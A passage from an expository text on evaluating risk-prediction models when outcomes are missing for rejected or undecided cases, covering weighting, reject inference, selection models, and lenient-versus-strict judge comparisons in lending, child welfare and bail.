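The choice of evaluation method can change which model looks best. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) compared two risk models for a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers want to know how likely a family is to be reported again within six months if nobody investigates. Unlike a lender, the county records an outcome for every call, but where there was an investigation, it may have reduced the risk. Only the calls without an investigation show what happens when nobody investigates, so they correspond to a lender's accepted loans.

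One model learned from all calls as if investigations made no difference, and the other learned only from calls that workers had not investigated. When predictions for more than 30,000 calls were compared with the recorded outcomes, the first model did better. A test on uninvestigated calls alone showed no difference between the models, and the second did better in the doubly robust evaluation. Coston and colleagues had run the same comparison on 100,000 simulated cases whose true outcomes were known. In that simulation, the doubly robust results were the most accurate, and the comparison with recorded outcomes ranked the worse model higher.

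Nobody knows the right answer for the real calls, so Coston and colleagues looked at what social workers did later. Among the children the county eventually removed from their homes, the model favoured by the doubly robust evaluation would have flagged 73% for investigation, and the other model only slightly more than half. This supports the doubly robust ranking, though indirectly, because a removal is a different event from a second report. The evaluation assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the later reports. Coston and colleagues think this may be reasonable because each call has over 1,000 features, but they acknowledge that nobody can test it.

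### Applicants with no accepted counterparts

Weighting cannot represent applicants whose acceptance probability is zero. If the officers had rejected every high scorer, the file would contain no high scorers' loans to weight, and the weighted cases would add up to 6,000 applicants instead of 10,000. A default model would still produce an estimate for the high scorers, but only by extrapolating from low scorers. Rambachan and colleagues rule this out by requiring "strict overlap", meaning that the acceptance probability never falls below some fixed positive number. They need this condition even though their methods allow for hidden information.

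*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural failures of overlap from random ones. A past cutoff causes a structural failure, which more data from the same lender will not fix. In a random failure, some kinds of applicants could have been accepted but by chance few or none were, so a larger dataset may fill the gap.

Experienced decision-makers can cause a structural failure even without a written cutoff. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that outcomes are never recorded for the cases experts find easiest to reject. This happens even if the records contain everything the experts knew. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants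 has none of their outcomes to learn from.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' judgement as the outcome when the estimated chance of observing one is below a small threshold, 5% in their experiments. They then use inverse probability weighting to correct the mix of the remaining cases. On data from the Allegheny County hotline, with the first referral for each of 47,305 children, this method made no difference to the ROC curve, probably because workers had dismissed few calls with near certainty. They then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed a large group of calls. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, but testing it on investigated calls did not reveal this.

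This fix suits cases where the experts are nearly certain of the outcome, such as a plainly harmless call, but a lender may reject people whose default risk is only 20%. If officers had rejected all 4,000 high scorers and the analyst recorded every one as a default, the new rule would appear to have a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of zero. In World A, the correct figures are 72.7% and 36.0%. The analyst would have assumed that the officers never turned away a good customer, which is one of the things the evaluation is meant to test.

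De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) warn in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that experts may also agree because they share errors or biases, and that the data alone cannot show whether this is the case. As a partial check, they suggest comparing how the method treats different demographic groups.

Coston and colleagues suggest dropping cases where the past decision was nearly certain, arguing that a decision-maker who already knows what to do needs no risk score. This is reasonable for a tool that advises call workers on doubtful cases, but a lender that wants to know whether its old cutoff was too strict would be dropping the applicants it needs to learn about.

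### Extreme weights and trimming

Acceptance probabilities close to zero make the estimates unstable even when overlap holds. Suppose the officers had accepted only 20 of the 4,000 high scorers, of whom 4 defaulted. Each accepted applicant would have a weight of 200. The estimated true positive rate would still be 72.7%, but one more default would raise it to 76.9%, and one fewer would lower it to 66.7%.

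Analysts can limit such weights in several ways, all of which change the estimate. Truncation, which caps the weights, keeps the original population but may introduce bias, as Liu, Wang and colleagues note. With a cap of 2, the estimated true positive rate in the lending example falls to 57.1%, about halfway back to the uncorrected 42.6%.

Trimming removes everyone whose acceptance probability is below a threshold, so the estimate describes only the applicants who remain. At a threshold of 30%, the example would lose all its high scorers. The new rule accepts everyone else, so its true positive rate among them would be zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues generally consider thresholds between 5% and 20%, but they acknowledge that there is no clear criterion in the literature for choosing one. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a medical study in which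 the weights were extreme and the estimates highly unstable, and the analysis was repeated on patients who had more than a 1% chance of receiving either treatment.

Overlap weighting avoids a threshold by giving most weight to people who could easily have been either accepted or rejected. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, recommend it for comparing medical treatments, because the comparison is most useful for patients whose choice of treatment is uncertain. It also gives more precise estimates than inverse weighting. In the lending example, it multiplies each accepted case by the probability of rejection, 0.1 for low scorers and 0.75 for high scorers, and gives a true positive rate of 84.7%. In World A, that rate is correct for a population with 58% high scorers, but only 40% of the lender's applicants are high scorers.

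### Diagnostics to report

Readers can tell whether a few cases dominate a weighted estimate only if the analyst publishes the distribution of the weights, including the largest weight. In the lending example, the largest weight is 4, which is small enough to avoid this problem.

An evaluation should report the effective sample size beside the actual one, and preferably do the same for the cases that matter most to each error rate. For example, the true positive rate depends on the 470 defaulters, whose effective number is about 340. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026), a study of 1,820 learners, reports a largest weight of 38.6 and an effective sample size of about 510. Because 97% of the learners were in the range of probabilities where the two groups it compared overlapped, a reader who saw only that percentage would have thought the estimate much more precise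 than it was.

The analyst should also report what share of applicants have no accepted counterparts, for instance because their acceptance probability is lower than that of any accepted case, and describe these applicants. If they make up 8% of applicants, the estimated error rates apply only to the other 92%.

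## Modelling the missing outcomes of rejected applicants

In reject inference, an analyst assigns an outcome, or a probability of one, to each rejected applicant and then trains or evaluates a model on all applicants. The regression estimate in the lending example was one version of this method, in which rejected applicants were assigned the default rates of accepted applicants with the same score. Other versions assign different values, and the resulting error rates can differ by tens of percentage points.

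### Extrapolation, parcelling and self-labelling

Extrapolation applies a model of the accepted applicants to the rejected ones. In its "fuzzy" form, each rejected high scorer counts as 0.2 of a defaulter and 0.8 of a repayer. The method assumes that acceptance depended only on recorded features, and it gives the error rates of World A. It changes the evaluation but often leaves the model unchanged. In *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) show that a logistic regression retrained on these fractional outcomes keeps exactly the same coefficients, because the added outcomes match its existing predictions exactly.

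Reclassification turns each prediction into a definite outcome, so the result depends on a threshold. A 50% threshold labels every rejected applicant in the example a repayer, while a 20% threshold labels every rejected high scorer a defaulter. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that a logistic regression trained on such labels makes predictions that are too close to 0 and 1, and that this bias remains however much data the lender has.

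Parcelling sorts applicants into score bands and multiplies the predicted default rate of the rejected applicants in each band by a chosen factor, usually above one. The analyst assumes that the loan officers had information missing from the data and guesses how much it should change the predicted rate. Ehrhardt and colleagues used a factor of 1.15 in their experiments, which they describe as common in-house practice, but they stress that no lender can estimate or test the factor from its own records. It is even doubtful that the factor should be above one, because some applicants without a loan were good customers who took a better offer elsewhere.

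In each round of self-labelling, the model labels the rejected applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and the analyst adds them to the training data and retrains the model for the next round. This assumes that confident predictions about rejected applicants are correct. If an early prediction is wrong, the error becomes part of the training data for later rounds.

| Method in the lending example | Default rate filled in, rejected low scorers | Default rate filled in, rejected high scorers | True positive rate | False positive rate |
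|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (World A) | 5% | 20% | 72.7% | 36.0% |
| Parcelling, factor 1.15 | 5.75% | 23% | 74.5% | 35.3% |
| Parcelling, factor 2 (World B) | 10% | 40% | 80.9% | 31.4% |
| Parcelling, factor 3 | 15% | 60% | 84.7% | 26.2% |
| Reclassification at 50% | 0% | 0% | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Reclassification at 20% | 0% | 100% | 92.2% | 12.3% |
| All rejected applicants default | 100% | 100% | 78.6% | 13.5% |

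Every row is consistent with the lender's file. Parcelling with a factor of 2 is exactly right in World B, but choosing that factor would have required already knowing the answer.

### Hand and Henley's objection

Hand and Henley asked in *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993) whether any of these methods can add information. Banasik and Crook summarise their argument in *Lean Models and Reject Inference*. If the same relationship between features and default holds for all applicants, a lender can learn it from accepted applicants, and leaving out rejected applicants only makes the estimates less precise. If rejected applicants follow a different relationship, a model fitted to accepted applicants is wrong for them, and the lender should replace it instead of using it to fill in their outcomes.

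The same point follows from the log-likelihood, the quantity that an analyst maximises when fitting a model. Let θ be the parameters of the default model and φ those of the acceptance model. Under selection on recorded features,

log-likelihood = (sum over accepted cases of log P(Yᵢ | Xᵢ; θ)) + (sum over all cases of log P(Dᵢ | Xᵢ; φ))

Rejected applicants appear only in the second sum, which does not contain θ. If the two sets of parameters are unrelated, the rejected applicants' features improve the model of who gets a loan but do not change the model of who defaults. When there is hidden information, the two sums no longer separate, but a rejected applicant's row still contains only the features and the fact of rejection.

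One reply is that a lender cannot know whether one relationship holds for all applicants, so it may as well use reject inference as a precaution. Banasik and Crook describe the method, on this view, as useless at worst. But in their own earlier tests, extrapolation was "useless but harmless", while reweighting made predictions worse.

Rejected applicants' features can help if the analyst also assumes a shape for the distribution of features among defaulters and among repayers. Suppose defaulters' incomes follow one bell curve and repayers' incomes another. All applicants' incomes then follow a mixture of the two, and every applicant's income helps to estimate the curves, even if the outcome is unknown. Ehrhardt and colleagues simulated data this way and found that a mixture model predicted better than logistic regression once the simulated lender rejected many people. On real loans, a similar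 model did slightly worse than logistic regression when few people were rejected and showed promise only when many were.

The method of Chang and Wiens also aims to get more out of limited data. It is a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing values and refitting the model. The method first fits a model to the tested patients. It then gives each untested patient the predicted risk as a "soft" label and refits the model with an added penalty that lowers the predicted risk of untested patients. The penalty is stronger for the kinds of patients doctors usually test and disappears where the chance of a test is zero, so the method gains no information about patients whom doctors never test.

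Chang and Wiens assume that the recorded features explain the illness and that testing depends only on those features and the patient's group, so their method does not address hidden information. Under the same assumptions, a model trained only on tested patients would also be right, given enough data. In simulations and in a partly simulated sepsis task, their method reduced the gap in performance between groups while ranking patients about as well as competing methods.

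### Selection models

Heckman's approach does address hidden information, by modelling the past decision and the outcome together. Version for a yes-or-no outcome, which Meng and Schmidt published in 1985, has two equations:

the lender accepts the applicant if a(X) + u > 0

the applicant would default if b(X) + v > 0

The functions a and b depend on recorded features. The term u covers everything else that made acceptance more likely, and v covers everything else that made default more likely. The model assumes that u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If officers rejected applicants for good reasons they did not record, ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, selection depends only on recorded features.

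The correlation ρ is hard to estimate. The file in the lending example gives four numbers: the acceptance rates of 90% and 25%, and the default rates of 5% and 20% among accepted applicants. The model has five unknowns, a and b for each of the two scores, plus ρ, so any value of ρ fits the file perfectly. If ρ is zero, 20% of the rejected high scorers would have defaulted, as in World A, but if ρ is about −0.33, 40% would have, as in World B.

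With many features, analysts usually estimate ρ by assuming that b is a straight line. Applicants who look risky on paper get loans only if u is large, so when ρ is negative, the ones who are accepted default less often than the line predicts. Analysts estimate ρ from this bend away from the line. But default risk might level off among risky applicants for some other reason, and analysts using the model would then wrongly attribute the bend to hidden information. With data on more loans, they could measure the bend more precisely but still could not tell what caused it. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) describes the Heckman model without further constraints as only weakly identified by its functional form.

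A variable that affects acceptance but is unrelated to default would make ρ much easier to estimate. Suppose a branch approves fewer loans on busy days, and how busy it is has nothing to do with who would repay. Splitting the example into busy and quiet days gives eight observed rates and only seven unknowns, because b is the same on both. If accepted applicants default less often on busy days, when approval is harder, the officers must have used hidden information to choose them.

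Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, studies variables that predict default but have no influence of their own on acceptance once the outcome and the other features are fixed. Such a "shadow variable" can also identify the missing outcomes. Lenders are unlikely to have one, because those trying to avoid defaults will use any recorded feature that predicts them when deciding whom to accept. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either.

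A selection model can fail even when the new scorecard omits an important feature. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, consider a bank that followed its old scorecard exactly. If the new scorecard leaves out one of the old one's features, such as court judgments for debt, it lacks information that the bank used. But the old scorecard still explains every decision, so u is zero and there is no correlation to estimate. The selection model can help only if something outside the recorded acceptance variables influenced decisions and also affects default.

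### Tests with known outcomes

Banasik and Crook tested the two-equation model on data from the lender that had accepted almost all applicants in 1997. As in their earlier study, they simulated stricter lenders and tested the resulting models on 3,222 applicants of every kind.

Under the strictest standard, the selection model and an ordinary one-equation model both had an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.805 for training on all applicants. The two models' AUCs differed by at most 0.0002 at every acceptance rate. The selection model's estimates of ρ ranged from −0.01 to −0.10, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Combining the selection model with reweighting classified only 57% of applicants correctly under the strictest standard, compared with 70% for the ordinary model.

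Banasik and Crook conclude that the selection model had negligible benefit. But a formula, rather than a loan officer with private knowledge, made the simulated decisions, so there was little hidden information for the model to detect. The result is stronger evidence about automated lenders than about lenders whose staff use their judgement.

The same experiment suggests that lenders most need to learn what share of rejected applicants would default. A logistic regression trained on the safest fifth of applicants classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, and one trained on everyone classified 73.7% correctly. Setting the first model's cutoff to match the true default rate among all applicants raised its accuracy to 72.6%. Knowing that rate therefore provided about two thirds of the improvement, without changing how the model ranked applicants.

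Using credit bureau records, Barakova and colleagues similarly found that leaving out rejected applicants made forecasts worse but hardly affected how well scores separated good customers from bad ones. They were evaluating an industry practice that responds to Hand and Henley by using outside data. If someone rejected by one lender borrows from another, the credit bureau records whether that loan went bad, and the analyst uses this as a proxy for the missing outcome. The proxy is real information about rejected applicants, but it covers only those who found credit elsewhere, perhaps for a different amount or at a different interest rate.

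When there are no such records, researchers often simulate rejected applicants by hiding the outcomes of some accepted ones. Ehrhardt and colleagues did this with three loan portfolios from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, containing about 200,000, 30,000 and 30,000 files. They raised the cutoff of the existing scorecard step by step, trained each method on the remaining loans and tested it on all the loans. No method was consistently better than a logistic regression that ignored the hidden cases. Like other tests on accepted applicants, these tests provide little evidence about the people the lender had actually rejected.

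### Domain constraints

In medicine, outside knowledge is often a known disease rate. Balachandar and colleagues build this rate into a model related to Heckman's, in which a patient's risk depends on recorded features and on an unrecorded factor that the doctor may notice. The patient's chance of being tested depends on that risk and on other influences, such as age-based screening policies.

Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints to their model. The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the whole population that has the disease. The expertise constraint specifies that some features affect testing only through the patient's risk. For example, height might affect a patient's chance of being tested for cancer only through its effect on her cancer risk. They prove that fixing one parameter of the model cannot, on average, make estimates of the others less precise. The proof covers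 only precision, so a wrong constraint could still lead to inaccurate estimates.

In the lending example, the lender would know from a prevalence constraint that 1,730 of the 10,000 applicants would default, which rules out World A. The lender could then infer that 1,260 of the rejected applicants would default, but not how many of those 1,260 were high scorers. The true positive rate depends on that number, which has to come from the rest of the model.

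Balachandar and colleagues applied the method to 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall prevalence at 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among untested women. Without this constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, contrary to medical evidence. Few women under 50 have a mammogram without a particular reason, so those who did were at unusually high risk. With the constraint, the implausible age pattern disappeared.

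Some untested women attended a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the model's predictions for the untested group. Among these returning women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were diagnosed during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. This supports the model's ranking, but women who return for another visit may differ from those who do not.

### Bias-aware self-learning and Bayesian evaluation at Monedo

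Kozodoi and colleagues had a better test group, 1,967 applicants whom Monedo had approved at random. They used this group only for testing. For training, they had 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applicants, with 2,409 features for each.

Their training method, bias-aware self-learning, labels only some of the rejected applicants:

1. An algorithm that detects unusual cases compares each rejected applicant with the accepted ones. The method drops those who differ most, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little.
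2. A simple logistic regression, trained on accepted applicants, scores a random sample of the rest.
3. The applicants with the lowest scores are labelled good and those with the highest scores bad. The method labels more bad cases than good ones, since rejected applicants should be riskier.
4. A more powerful model, based on decision trees, trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

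Using different models for labelling and for the final scorecard makes a model less likely to reinforce its own errors. Labelling every rejected applicant would have removed more of the bias in the training data, but the researchers found that errors in the added labels made predictions worse.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
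| Label all of them as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Two-equation model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model with decision trees | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reclassification | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last column averages over policies that accept between 20% and 40% of applicants. Most of the older methods give nearly the same results as ignoring rejected applicants. Monedo's loan decisions were fully automated, which may explain why the Heckman models improved results so little. In simulations, a Heckman model became the better choice once manual decisions replaced more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

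Kozodoi and colleagues use the term Bayesian evaluation for a method that tests a screening rule on accepted and rejected applicants together. The outcomes of accepted applicants are known. The analyst gives each rejected applicant a probability of default, taken from the scores used at the time or from an existing scorecard, and uses it to draw a random outcome. The analyst then calculates the screening rule's AUC or error rate for the whole group, repeats the draw and calculation many times, and averages the results. The method is called Bayesian because the probabilities serve as a prior, although the procedure never updates them.

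On the random group, its estimates of the AUC were typically wrong by 0.011, compared with 0.123 for evaluation on accepted applicants and 0.128 for reweighting. Its estimates of the default rate among those accepted were typically wrong by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the other two methods. The researchers advise matching the proportions of accepted and rejected applicants to those in the population. Monedo's file probably contains too few rejected applicants. Monedo had historically accepted only 20 to 40% of applicants, and even if every rejected applicant in the file had defaulted, the default rate in the whole file would have been 58%, below the 66% in the random group.

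Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training raises the expected return per dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points and better evaluation by up to 5.76. They calculated the return from the default rate, p, the interest rate, i, and the share of the debt lost after a default, L:

return per dollar = (1 + i)(1 − p × L) − 1

The interest rate i is assumed to average 17.33%, a figure from statistics on American consumer loans, because the aim was to illustrate the microloan market. With default rates of 23.9% and 22.1%, the formula gives the 2.07-point difference in return only if the lender recovers nothing from defaulters. In that case both scorecards lose money, about 10.7 and 8.6 cents per dollar lent. If the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe, the scorecards instead earn about 3.3 and 4.4 cents per dollar.

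The larger gain comes from choosing how many applicants to accept. As in the lending example, evaluation on accepted applicants makes looser policies look too safe, so the lender accepts too many people. The advantage of Bayesian evaluation was greatest when defaults cost between 40% and 80% of the debt. When losses are very low or nearly total, every evaluation method leads to the same policy, and the advantage shrinks. The two maximum gains arise under different conditions, but they support the researchers' view that lenders can gain more from correcting the evaluation than from correcting the training.

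### Judging a model on inferred outcomes

Few lenders have a randomly approved group. Without one, testing a model on outcomes it helped to fill in can make the model look more accurate than it is. For example, reclassification at 20% gives the new rule a true positive rate of 92.2% and a false positive rate of 12.3%, the best combination in the first table. These figures are unreliable because the rule rejects high scorers, and the analyst used the same score to label every rejected high scorer a defaulter. Ehrhardt and colleagues call performance figures for rejected applicants with inferred outcomes "deceptive".

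Bayesian evaluation is less circular because it treats a 20% risk as a 20% risk instead of a certain default, but its estimates still depend on the probabilities supplied. In the lending example, using the default rates of accepted applicants as the prior would give an estimated true positive rate of about 72.7% in both World A and World B. If the prior comes from one of two models under comparison, that model also has an advantage, since the invented outcomes will tend to agree with it. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues found that even badly distorted priors gave better estimates than ignoring rejected applicants. That is a good reason to prefer Bayesian evaluation to evaluation on accepted cases, but a lender that has not approved some applicants at random cannot tell how distorted its own prior is.

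Fairness checks can be circular in the same way. *Reject Inference*, a study of loans from the American platform Lending Club, warns that if past decisions unfairly rejected members of a protected group, filling in their outcomes may amplify the bias. A check based on the same inferred outcomes could miss the added bias.

Kickout, a measure from an earlier version of the self-learning work, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019), is meant to avoid inferred outcomes. It compares the applicants a model would accept before and after reject inference. The score improves when the corrected model drops known defaulters and worsens when it drops known good customers. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* (ICLR 2026) uses kickout to test another self-labelling method, which combines outlier detection with confident predictions. The method consistently beat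 established ones on kickout but was only competitive on AUC, and the paper reports a trade-off between the two measures. A high kickout score shows that the corrected model has removed known defaulters from the accepted group, but not whether the previously rejected applicants who replace them would repay.

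## Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When several people decide similar cases and some are more lenient than others, the records contain some of the outcomes that would otherwise have to be guessed through reject inference. For example, if a strict judge detains a defendant who has missed two court dates, nobody learns whether he would have returned for trial. But a more lenient judge releases many defendants like him, and the court records who returned.

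Comparing a lenient judge with a strict one works only if both get the same kinds of defendants. This is roughly true in many courts, because cases go to whichever judge is on duty that day. If chance decides who hears a case, the two groups of defendants are alike on average in their risk, their recorded features and everything the records leave out. Any difference between the judges' results must then come from the judges. The method needs no assumption about how the judges decide, so they can use information that isn't in the records.

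### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea to compare algorithms with human decision-makers. They called their method contraction because it starts with the people a lenient judge released and shrinks that group.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 fail to return for trial. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 75 fail to return. An algorithm has given every defendant a risk score, and the court wants to know whether it would do better than the strict judge at the same release rate. Contraction takes five steps:

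1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows the outcome for all of them.
2. Rank them by risk score.
3. Detain the riskiest, on paper, until 800 remain. This removes 100 people.
4. Count the failures among the 800. If 30 of the 100 removed defendants had failed to return, 60 failures remain.
5. Divide by the 1,000 cases. The failure rate is 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for the strict judge.

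The method only detains people whom a judge had released, so their outcomes are known. The strict judge detained 100 more people than the lenient judge and had 15 fewer failures. The algorithm also detained 100 more than the lenient judge, but had 30 fewer failures. Detaining 100 of the 900 released people at random would have prevented about 10 failures.

With only 1,000 cases per judge, the difference of 1.5 percentage points could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 3.7 points. Each judge would need about 2,150 cases for a difference of that size to be statistically significant. Researchers therefore usually pool judges of similar leniency.

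### The algorithm without the lenient judge

The 6.0% applies to a two-stage policy in which the lenient judge detains 100 people and the algorithm then selects 100 more to detain. A court that used the algorithm alone might get a different result.

Suppose the algorithm would release the 800 lowest-scoring of the 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge released 760 of them, of whom 55 failed to return, and detained the other 40. If none of those 40 would have failed, the algorithm's failure rate across all 1,000 defendants is 5.5%. If all of them would have failed, it is 9.5%. The strict judge's rate of 7.5% lies between the two, so we cannot tell from the records whether the algorithm or the strict judge is better.

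The algorithm does better if fewer than 20 of the 40 would have failed. Only 7% of the other 760 failed, but the rate could be much higher among these 40. The lenient judge released nine defendants in ten and still detained them despite their low scores, perhaps for a good reason that is missing from the file.

Contraction gives the algorithm's own failure rate only if the algorithm would also have detained everyone the lenient judge detained. A more lenient judge detains fewer people, so there are fewer whom the algorithm might have released. For a court that plans to keep its judges and add a warning for high-risk releases, the relevant figure is anyway the two-stage failure rate, where the algorithm screens only the people a judge has decided to release.

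### Bounds from leniency

The same records put bounds on the base rate, the share of all defendants who would fail to return if the court released everyone. The lenient judge's cases include 90 known failures and 100 detained defendants. The base rate is 9% if none of those detained would have failed and 19% if all of them would have. The strict judge's cases include 75 known failures and 200 unknown outcomes, which gives a range of 7.5% to 27.5%. Because the cases were assigned at random, both ranges describe the same base rate, so it must be between 9% and 19%.

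In symbols, let Z be the judge who hears the case. For every judge z,

P(Y = 1 | Z = z) ≤ P(Y\* = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | Z = z) + P(D = 0 | Z = z)

The analyst takes the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. Economists call Z an instrumental variable because it changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. A lender's busy and quiet days would serve as an instrumental variable in a selection model, but these bounds do not need that model's assumptions about normal distributions.

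In this example the strict judge's records added nothing. That always happens when the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released. The second judge helps if the two are strict about different things. Suppose half the cases are thefts and half are drug offences, and the judge who is stricter overall is the more lenient one in drug cases:

| Cases per judge | Lenient judge: released, failed | Possible failures | Strict judge: released, failed | Possible failures | Compatible with both |
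|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 thefts | 490, 30 | 30–40 | 340, 13 | 13–173 | 30–40 |
| 500 drug offences | 410, 60 | 60–150 | 460, 62 | 62–102 | 62–102 |
| All 1,000 | 900, 90 | 90–190 | 800, 75 | 75–275 | 92–142 |

Calculating the bounds separately for each offence and then adding them up narrows the possible range of the base rate to between 9.2% and 14.2%, half its original width.

Sometimes the ranges do not overlap. If 200 of the strict judge's 800 released defendants had failed to return, that judge's range would be 20% to 40%, entirely above the other judge's range of 9% to 19%. This would mean that either the judges heard different kinds of cases, or they influenced defendants in some way other than by releasing or detaining them. Comparing the ranges therefore tests the assumption behind the bounds, but only weakly, because wide ranges will usually overlap.

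### Bail in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied contraction to bail decisions in New York City. Their data cover 758,027 defendants who were arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 and needed a judge's decision on pretrial release. The judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear in court. Under state law, New York judges are supposed to consider only this risk, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict it. The algorithm adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

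Some of the judges' releases look like mistakes even without a comparison of lenient and strict judges. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm scored as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. But the judges may have known how risky these defendants were and been reluctant to jail anyone. The researchers therefore looked at which additional defendants stricter judges detain. If strict judges rank defendants correctly by risk, these should be the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release.

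Because New York does not assign cases to judges by lottery, Kleinberg and colleagues compared only judges who had worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. They argue that the cases in a Brooklyn courthouse on one Monday in February 2009, for example, look much like those on another Monday that month. There were 577 such groups with at least five judges, averaging 909 cases each. Within these groups, the average recorded features of the cases did not appear to vary with the judge's leniency.

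The researchers then divided the judges into fifths. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest about 61%. The table starts from the most lenient fifth and shows what stricter judges achieved by detaining more people, alongside what the algorithm could have achieved.

| Change from the most lenient fifth | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
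|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share detained | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Judges' reduction in failures to appear | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Algorithm's reduction with the same rise in detention | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Rise in detention the algorithm needs to match the judges | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

The second fifth of judges could have chosen all their extra detainees from the 12.0% of defendants with the highest risk scores, but only a third came from that group. The judges also had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the algorithm was compared with judges who already had some statistical help.

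All the figures in the table come from recorded outcomes, as does an estimate for a system that would warn judges when they were about to release a risky defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate that detaining an extra 1% of defendants this way would reduce failures to appear by nearly 5%, provided the judges heeded every warning.

### Re-ranking all defendants

In a separate exercise, the researchers estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision. At the judges' own release rate, there would be 24.7% fewer failures to appear. Alternatively, the court could keep the number of failures constant and detain about 42% fewer people, reducing the share in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%.

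These estimates rest partly on imputed outcomes, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned these people the same risk as released defendants with similar recorded features, assuming that the two groups were equally risky. If the judges also acted on unrecorded information, such as a gang tattoo that predicts trouble, the algorithm would look better than it is.

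To see how much the result depended on the imputed outcomes, the researchers broke the change down into swaps. In each swap, the algorithm jails someone the judges had released and releases someone they had jailed. Most of the reduction in failures came from jailing people the judges had released, whose outcomes are on record.

Kleinberg and colleagues also varied the assumed risk of detained defendants, using lenient judges' decisions to determine how far the data could be trusted. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants with a predicted risk of 20%, a typical judge releases 55 and a lenient one releases 70. If 20% of those released fail in both groups, there are 11 failures among the 55 and 14 among the 70. The 15 additional people whom the lenient judge releases therefore account for 3 failures, also a rate of 20%. This provides evidence about 15 of the 45 people the typical judge detained,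 but none about the 30 whom the lenient judge also detained. For defendants like these 30, Kleinberg and colleagues multiplied the predicted risk by a factor, α, and capped the result at 100%. With α = 2, the assumed risk would be 40%, and with an infinite α, all 30 would be assumed to fail.

| Assumed risk of people whom even lenient judges detained | Fewer failures, same share detained | Fewer people detained, same failures |
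|---|---|---|
| As predicted from recorded features (α = 1) | 24.7% | 42% |
| Certain to fail (infinite α) | 14.4% | 19% |

The gains remained large for a wide range of values of α. Even in the worst case, the algorithm kept 58% of its advantage in preventing failures and 44% of its advantage in reducing detention. The detention advantage shrank more because reducing detention means releasing people whom the judges had jailed.

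Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the re-ranking exercise on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban US counties, counting new arrests as well as missed court dates. The estimated gains were smaller, with 18.8% fewer bad outcomes or 24.5% fewer people detained.

A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent violence or avoid racial disparities, and would then look worse than the algorithm without having made a mistake. In the New York simulation, however, the algorithm trained on missed court dates also reduced arrests for violent crime by 15%. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 90.1% of people in jail under the algorithm, compared with 88.9% under the judges. A judge with these other aims would therefore have little reason to prefer the existing decisions, unless the imputed outcomes are badly wrong.

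A later study supports a more cautious version of the finding. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The estimate does not show how the other judges perform.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

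Another way to account for the missing outcomes is to measure how the failure rate changes from strict judges to lenient ones, then extend that trend to estimate the failure rate of a hypothetical judge who releases everybody. That rate would be the base rate for all defendants.

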